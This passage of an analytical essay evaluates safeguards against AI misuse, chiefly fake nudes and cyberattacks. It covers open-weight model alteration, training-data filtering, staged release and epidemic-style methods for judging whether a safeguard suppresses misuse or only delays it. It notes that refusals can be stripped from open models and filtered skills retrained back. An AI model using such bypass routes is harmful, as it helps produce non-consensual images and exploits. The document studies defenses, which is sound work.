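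The archive stores no model files itself and depends on links to other sites, which is a weak point. About a quarter of its harmful models have files on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts uploaded them. Hugging Face could therefore break many of the links without the archive's cooperation. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share identifiers of banned models and trace their mirrored copies. This would make removals less independent, and takedowns work best when removals are not independent. It would not affect a host that refuses to take part.

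### Open and closed image models

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted service. The company removed sexual images from the training data, filtered requests and results, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. In August, Stability AI released the first version of its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, with open weights. The model came with a license and a content filter, but users could switch the filter off, and the training data included sexual images.

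Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake nudes of individuals on a large scale. Altered versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making them. This comparison shows which model abusers chose, but not how much abuse DALL-E 2's safeguards prevented, because from August onward anyone it refused could use Stable Diffusion instead. OpenAI's safeguards kept its own service from becoming a major source of fake nudes, but they may have spared few victims.

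Later versions of Stable Diffusion allow a closer comparison, because Stability AI released all of them with open weights. The company filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. After users complained, it appears to have dropped this filtering for the XL version, released in July 2023. The table shows how many models built on each version carried a sexual-content tag on Civitai.

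| Version | Adult content filtered from training data? | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2 | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| XL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

People built 99.5% fewer sexual models on version 2 than on version 1, but mostly because version 2 was unpopular in general. The ratios of sexual to other models imply that people built only about 930 other models on version 2, compared with roughly 76,000 on version 1. The ratio is a fairer measure of the filter's effect, and it was about 60% lower for version 2. Even so, overall abuse may not have fallen, since everyone could keep using version 1. One user wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual images.

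Video generation is now similarly concentrated. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open-weight video models. One family accounted for 62% of search results for sexual video models on Civitai and a related archive, and for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. It also accounted for 91% of the other videos there, so its lead on Civitai is mostly due to general popularity. But on Reddit, its share was 40% in the sexual forums and 16% in the others, which suggests a particular appeal for sexual content.

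Because so much use depends on one model family, its developer could have prevented more misuse than any host can now. The developer's technical report has only one sentence about filtering sexual material from the training data, and the filtering was evidently too weak. None of the ten developers reported testing whether users could restore sexual content through further training.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are useful even though unsafe models are already in circulation. Many people who make fake nudes, they say, are teenagers with little technical skill, so any added difficulty will stop some of them. They cite research on digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material.

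The argument is sound for casual users, and the Grok surge showed how much convenience matters to them. The comparison with piracy is less exact, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. Friction also falls when a skilled person alters a model once and builds a website around it. A teenager who could never alter a model can use a nudify site in minutes, so safeguards on models have to be combined with action against the sites.

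### Safeguards built in before release

Refusal training gives little lasting protection, because anyone who removes the refusals can use the harmful knowledge still in the model. Filtering the training data protects better, since even altered copies lack what the model never learned. Coverage is then complete for that model because every copy has the safeguard, and the remaining problem is how well the filtering works.

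O'Brien and co-authors tested such filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). According to Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, it greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but discarded many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for an entire field of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Whether filtering can work for hacking is unclear, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

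Someone with enough suitable data can still teach a filtered model what it is missing and publish the result. Suppose about 1,000 people can do this, roughly the number of producers that 10a Labs counted, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing both. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. To reduce it to 10%, the chance per person would have to be about one in 10,000, so the filter has to discourage almost everyone who could undo it.

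That is more realistic for biology, where few people have both the expertise and the data, than for sexual images, which are available everywhere. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, make a related point about add-ons, which were about 96% of the 231,252 models they collected from Civitai. Users train add-ons on their own small collections, so cleaning the base model's training data has a limited effect on what the add-ons learn.

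#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, on October 23, 2026, and said it had filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
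|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. An attacker can also use the DeepSeek model, which scores 85.7%, the highest among the downloadable models in the table. The unfiltered model scored 90.5%, so switching to DeepSeek cancels about half of the reduction.

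Other developers might also have to filter their models before the removal of these skills made much difference. Moonshot's results also don't show how easily further training could restore the skills. The company still had good reason to rely on something other than refusals. When American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to the US standards agency NIST.

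A model's size also gives some protection. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the new model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. By contrast, 41% of the entries that 10a Labs mapped were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good laptop. Many users of the largest open models will have to rent computers or go through a hosting company, which can monitor them and close their accounts. This protection will weaken as smaller models catch up.

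### Delay as a benefit

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability usually appears first in hosted services, where providers can filter requests and ban accounts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match the scores of the leading closed models. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

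Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking, Barry finds a lag of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of 6 to 12 months for general ability. The lag may have shrunk since then, but the methods differ too much to be sure.

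Even a three-month delay can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a new hosted model can find security flaws in widely used software, and the software's owners fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after 93 days, 35% of the flaws are left for attackers to exploit. If it appears after six and a half months, 11% are left. If the owners do nothing until attacks begin, the delay postpones the damage without reducing the number of flaws.

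Delaying a misuse can help even when there is nothing to fix. If the misuse would do steady harm until a better defense arrives in two years, delaying it by six months prevents a quarter of the harm. It is mostly too late to do this for fake nudes, because capable image and video models are already public.

A developer can add to the delay by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this staged release because the developer can see how people misuse the model while every copy can still be corrected. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4, which was 12 days after the hosted version. That is shorter than the two weeks xAI took to announce its filter during the Grok surge.

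## Telling suppression from delay in the data

A safeguard that only delays a misuse can produce nearly the same figures for weeks as one that suppresses it. A provider that has suppressed the misuse should keep its safeguard as it is, but if it has only delayed the misuse, it needs a stronger safeguard before the delay ends. The Spanish government faced the same problem of telling suppression from delay with COVID-19 in March 2020.

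### The Spanish forecast

Spain closed its schools and universities on March 11 and allowed only essential trips from March 14. Castro and colleagues fitted the confinement model to the number of active cases up to March 29, when growth was already slowing. Their Bayesian method gave every set of parameters a probability based on the data and on prior assumptions. They estimated a 26% chance that the measures would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that growth would only slow.

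The data covered only 18 days of restrictions. At that stage, the failing and successful lockdowns compared earlier are still almost impossible to tell apart.

Spain closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, and active cases peaked around April 18. The forecast applied only to the earlier measures, so the peak doesn't prove it wrong. Castro and colleagues think the stricter rules may have played an important part, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Even after the peak, with data up to May 9, the likely dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

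The outlook also varied by region, with almost no chance of suppression in several of them under the first lockdown. A national total can hide such differences. Suppose 900 cases are in places where cases fall by 10% a week, and 100 are in places where they rise by 10% a week. The total falls for 11 weeks, from 1,000 to about 570, and then starts to rise. A total across several platforms could mislead a provider in the same way.

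### When the peak comes

In the confinement model, cases peak when R falls to 1, which happens when the free share of the population reaches 1/R0. Putting that value into the earlier formula for the free share and solving for time gives

t = [1/(p + q)] × ln[βq / (γ(p + q) − βp)]

where t is the number of days since confinement began. The expression γ(p + q) − βp is positive only if R0 × p/(p + q) is below 1, which is the condition for suppression. If confinement is too weak, the free share levels off above 1/R0 and R never falls to 1. The formula then requires the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value. Cases will still peak eventually, when susceptible people run out, but the formula leaves this out because it assumes that cases stay rare.

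The table uses the β, q and γ from the Spanish fit and varies only the rate at which people leave confinement (p).

| Confined people who leave each day | Days until the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54 |
| 0.2% | 62 |
| 0.3% | 87 |
| 0.32% | 122 |
| 0.33% or more | Confinement brings no peak |

Between 0.3% and 0.33%, the forecast changes from about three months to never. No provider is likely to know its safeguard's bypass rate that precisely.

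### What more data can settle

Better data would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Castro and colleagues used the model to generate error-free case numbers from the median parameters of the Spanish fit, which describe a lockdown that fails. When they fitted the model to the growing phase of these data, it still gave the lockdown a 3% chance of success. The figure for the real data was 26%, so noise and whatever the model leaves out probably explain much of the doubt about Spain. But even with perfect data, the range of forecast case numbers soon became wide.

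Adding days of data did not always narrow the forecast. One likely reason is that a new observation can move the estimate closer to the threshold, where small differences in the parameters matter most.

R0 is particularly hard to estimate from a rising curve. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) simulated an epidemic with an R0 of 3, added noise to the daily counts, and estimated R0 from the data up to the peak. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, which would put the critical coverage anywhere between 47% and 80%. Early growth depends on the transmission rate minus the recovery rate (β − γ), so raising both by the same amount changes R0 but hardly changes the curve.

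The growth rate itself is much easier to estimate. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) measured how quickly each feature of a simulated outbreak can be learned from data. After five days of data, the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than at the start, while R0 and the final size remained poorly known for much longer. That outbreak initially grew by about 73% a day, so a slower one would take longer to measure. They also found that less severe outbreaks are generally harder to learn about, so the more a safeguard weakens a misuse, the harder its effect is to estimate.

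An evaluator can tell suppression from slowing without knowing R0. If a type of misuse spreads by contact, its growth rate is negative exactly when R is below 1.

### Choosing what to count

The count of misuse should not depend on the safeguard. Blocked requests and banned accounts are therefore poor measures. A new filter, for example, creates blocked requests even if misuse attempts have not changed. Better options are to run the same detector on stored random samples of output from before and after the change, or to count reports to an independent hotline whose procedures have stayed the same.

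New users and repeat use also need separate counts. If 1,000 people make 10 fake nudes each and later 600 people make 20 each, the number of images rises by 20% while the number of users falls by 40%. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted contributors as newly active if they had posted nothing in the previous two months. A similar rule would work for many platforms, although it would count banned users who open new accounts as new users.

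Even the number of new users can be misleading just after a safeguard starts. Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* that a sudden drop in transmission can make daily new cases fall temporarily although the epidemic is still growing. By their early estimates for Germany, 100 current cases cause 41 new ones a day while 12 end. If transmission halves overnight, they cause about 21. That is still more than the 12 that end, so the epidemic keeps growing, and daily new cases return to their old level in about eight days.

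The date attached to each case matters too. Dehning and colleagues used German cases, dated by when they were reported, to estimate how daily growth changed after three rounds of measures. It fell from 30% to 12% after large events were cancelled, to 2% after schools and many shops closed, and to −3% after most contacts were banned. Only the last step turned growth into decline, but the first two had achieved about 85% of the total reduction, so crediting the last step alone would badly underrate them.

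Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany*, instead estimated when people had caught the disease. They found that new infections began to fall between March 9 and 13, before the school closures and the contact ban. Dehning's team reanalyzed better data and argued that this fall could have been temporary, with R still above 1. The two groups disagreed about which measures had stopped the growth of the same epidemic.

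For AI misuse, an evaluator should use the date when someone first used the tool, if logs record it, because victims may not discover and report an image until months later. If only reports are available, the evaluator has to allow for the delay. In Germany, a change in transmission took about two weeks to show fully in reported cases.

The evaluator should also list places users might move to, such as rival services, downloadable models and private groups, and start counting activity there before the safeguard begins, so that any rise can be detected. Some users stay and relabel what they post. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not rule this out on one of their sites, where uploaders choose their own categories.

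### Building a comparison

An interrupted time series extends the trend from before a measure and compares it with what happened afterwards. In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) illustrate the method with Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Using 59 months of data, they found that hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower after the ban than the earlier trend predicted.

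The method distinguishes a one-time change in level from a change in slope. For a misuse that spreads, the logarithm of the weekly count can follow these two lines:

before: A + g₁t

after: A + D + g₂t

Here t is the number of weeks since the safeguard began, A is the starting level, D is the immediate jump, and g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates before and after. If g₂ is still above zero, the safeguard has slowed misuse but not suppressed it, even if the initial drop was large (a very negative D). Suppression requires g₂ below zero, however small the initial drop.

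Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding in advance what kind of change to expect and after what delay. An evaluator who instead tries several kinds of change and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

The old trend might have changed anyway, so a comparison series makes the result more convincing. One option is a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unaffected places. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used this method.

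Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that the method can mislead if a ban or other measure also affects the comparison places, as it does when users move to them. Suppose misuse is steady at 1,000 cases a week on a platform and in its synthetic control. After a ban, it falls to 700 on the platform but rises to 1,100 in the control as some users move there. The gap suggests that the ban prevented 400 cases a week, but the total has fallen by only 200. Places likely to receive displaced users therefore belong in the total, not in the comparison.

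People may also react before a measure starts, so Abadie recommends moving the assumed starting date back to before any such reaction. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved theirs from April 28 to March 16, the estimated weekly increase in posts on Website A rose only from 737 to 763. They still could not tell which event had caused the increase.

### How long to measure

The uncertainty in an estimated growth rate shrinks quickly as the series gets longer. Suppose weekly counts typically vary by about 10% around their trend, and the errors in different weeks are independent. The 95% margin of error for weekly growth is then about 9 percentage points after four weeks, 3 after eight and 1 after 16. If the true growth rate is 2% a week, an evaluator needs about 11 weeks of data to distinguish it from zero. If high weeks tend to follow high weeks, the evaluator will need more data.

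If an outside source brings in new users, the total can grow even when R is below 1, so the evaluator also needs the survey, described earlier, of how users first found the tool.

### Testing for a threshold

A single before-and-after comparison can suggest that a safeguard worked, but it can't show a threshold, because it measures growth at only two levels of coverage and many curves pass through two points. A test needs several similar populations at different levels of coverage. If a threshold exists, growth should change from positive to negative at about the same coverage in each group of platforms tested.

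In this invented example, 1,000 people a week take up the same misuse on each of five platforms, and this number grows at a continuous rate of 10% a week. Each platform then applies a perfect safeguard to a different share of the people who have not yet taken it up.

In the straight-line response, people discover the misuse through advertising whose reach grows by 10% a week. The safeguard removes the people it covers and changes nothing else. In the threshold response, the misuse spreads by contact, and a case lasts ten weeks on average. The R0 is 2, so the critical coverage is 50%. Susceptible people remain plentiful in both versions.

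| Platform | Coverage | New users a week at the start | Straight line: weekly growth | New users a week after 12 weeks | Threshold: weekly growth | New users a week after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 900 | 10% | 2,990 | 8% | 2,350 |
| B | 30% | 700 | 10% | 2,320 | 4% | 1,130 |
| C | 45% | 550 | 10% | 1,830 | 1% | 620 |
| D | 60% | 400 | 10% | 1,330 | −2% | 310 |
| E | 80% | 200 | 10% | 660 | −6% | 100 |

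The first week's figures are identical in both versions, so they cannot be used to tell which response is occurring. After that, the straight-line version has the same growth on every platform, while in the threshold version growth changes sign between platforms C and D. If advertising were shrinking instead, misuse in the straight-line version would decline at the same rate on all five platforms, whatever their coverage.

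In the threshold version, weekly growth falls steadily, by two points for every ten points of coverage, and the threshold is the coverage at which growth reaches zero. A sharp drop in growth between two similar levels of coverage would suggest social reinforcement instead.

Five platforms is a small sample. If coverage made no difference and misuse happened to decline on two of them, there would still be a one in ten chance that those two had the highest coverage. The order of all five growth rates is stronger evidence, because the chance that growth would be lower at each higher level of coverage by luck is only one in 120. The evidence would be stronger still if growth also turned to decline near 50% coverage in a second group of platforms, and if an independent estimate of R0 predicted that threshold.

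Migration can produce the same pattern, because users who gradually leave D and E for A would also make misuse fall where coverage is high and rise where it is low. The evaluator has to check where new users on A came from. Platforms with different R0s would also have different thresholds, which could make a threshold harder to detect. Platforms that choose high coverage may differ in other ways too, for example because a scandal has already made their users more cautious.

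A provider that runs many communities could avoid the last problem by assigning coverage at random. A weaker but more practical alternative is to introduce a safeguard in different places at different times, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest.

Existing studies provide parts of such a test. *The effect of social distance measures on COVID-19 epidemics in Europe* estimates growth before and after each country's most likely turning point. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026) compares Stack Exchange communities that banned AI-written material with similar ones that did not. But because each community either has a ban or doesn't, this comparison cannot identify the coverage at which growth turns negative. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) note that studies of moderation often examine only one or a few measures, and they assemble before-and-after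 data on many. Adding each measure's coverage to such a dataset would make it much easier to look for a threshold.

### How the reading goes wrong

Even a careful comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion:

- Better detection can make a successful safeguard look like a failure. If misuse falls from 1,000 cases to 800 while the share detected rises from 20% to 40%, the recorded number rises from 200 to 320. The opposite also happens. Küchenhoff and colleagues cite research in which the share of German infections that were detected halved in about six weeks. That alone would make daily growth look about 1.7 percentage points lower than it was. Rechecking old samples with the new detector helps to correct for such changes.
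- Hidden migration can make slowing look like suppression. Private groups and models running on home computers leave few public traces, so a fall on every visible platform is still incomplete evidence. Surveys and reports from victims may reveal some of what the platforms miss.
- A novelty may simply have worn off, which is one reason the effect of Grok's filter is uncertain. A similar craze elsewhere, or the same one in a country without the safeguard, would be a useful comparison.
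- A stronger tool may arrive at the same time. Suppose R is 1.5 and a safeguard reduces it to 0.9, but an easier app then multiplies it by 1.5. R becomes 1.35 and misuse grows, although it would have been 2.25 without the safeguard. The comparison series must include places where people can use the new tool too.
- Several safeguards may start together. Küchenhoff and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the effects of Germany's measures, because many came at once and people were also changing their behavior voluntarily. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of research on online platforms, gives a similar warning about interrupted time series. Starting the safeguards a few weeks apart, or in a different order on different platforms, would help to separate them.

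### Acting when the data fit both

Castro and colleagues, who favored strong early measures, don't consider a slowdown a reason to wait. But a provider must also consider lawful users, who may have to live with a stricter filter for years. It should therefore set a review date in advance and decide what to do in each of three situations.

If the whole margin of error for growth is below zero, and misuse is also declining in the places where users might have gone, the provider should keep the safeguard and continue measuring. If the whole margin is above zero, it should strengthen the safeguard or extend its coverage. If the margin includes zero, the data fit both suppression and slowing, and the provider should strengthen the safeguard when

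P × L > K

P is the probability that misuse is still growing. If it is, L is the extra harm from waiting until the next review. K is the cost of the stricter safeguard over the same period. Suppose eight weeks of the data described above give a growth rate of 1% a week. If growth and decline seemed equally likely beforehand, P is about 74%, the same as in the Spanish forecast, and the provider should adopt the stricter safeguard if L is more than about 1.4 times K. Even if P were 26%, the provider should adopt it if L were more than about four times K.

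Comparing L with K takes judgment, because they measure different effects, often on different people. Fake nudes of schoolchildren do severe harm, while refusing to undress people in photographs burdens lawful users little, so a provider should act even when growth is fairly unlikely. A filter that also blocks legitimate security research burdens lawful users much more, and waiting for clearer data may be reasonable if the misuse does only modest harm.

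If the stricter safeguard brings a clear decline, the provider may eventually want to relax it. It should do so in one community first and watch the growth rate there.
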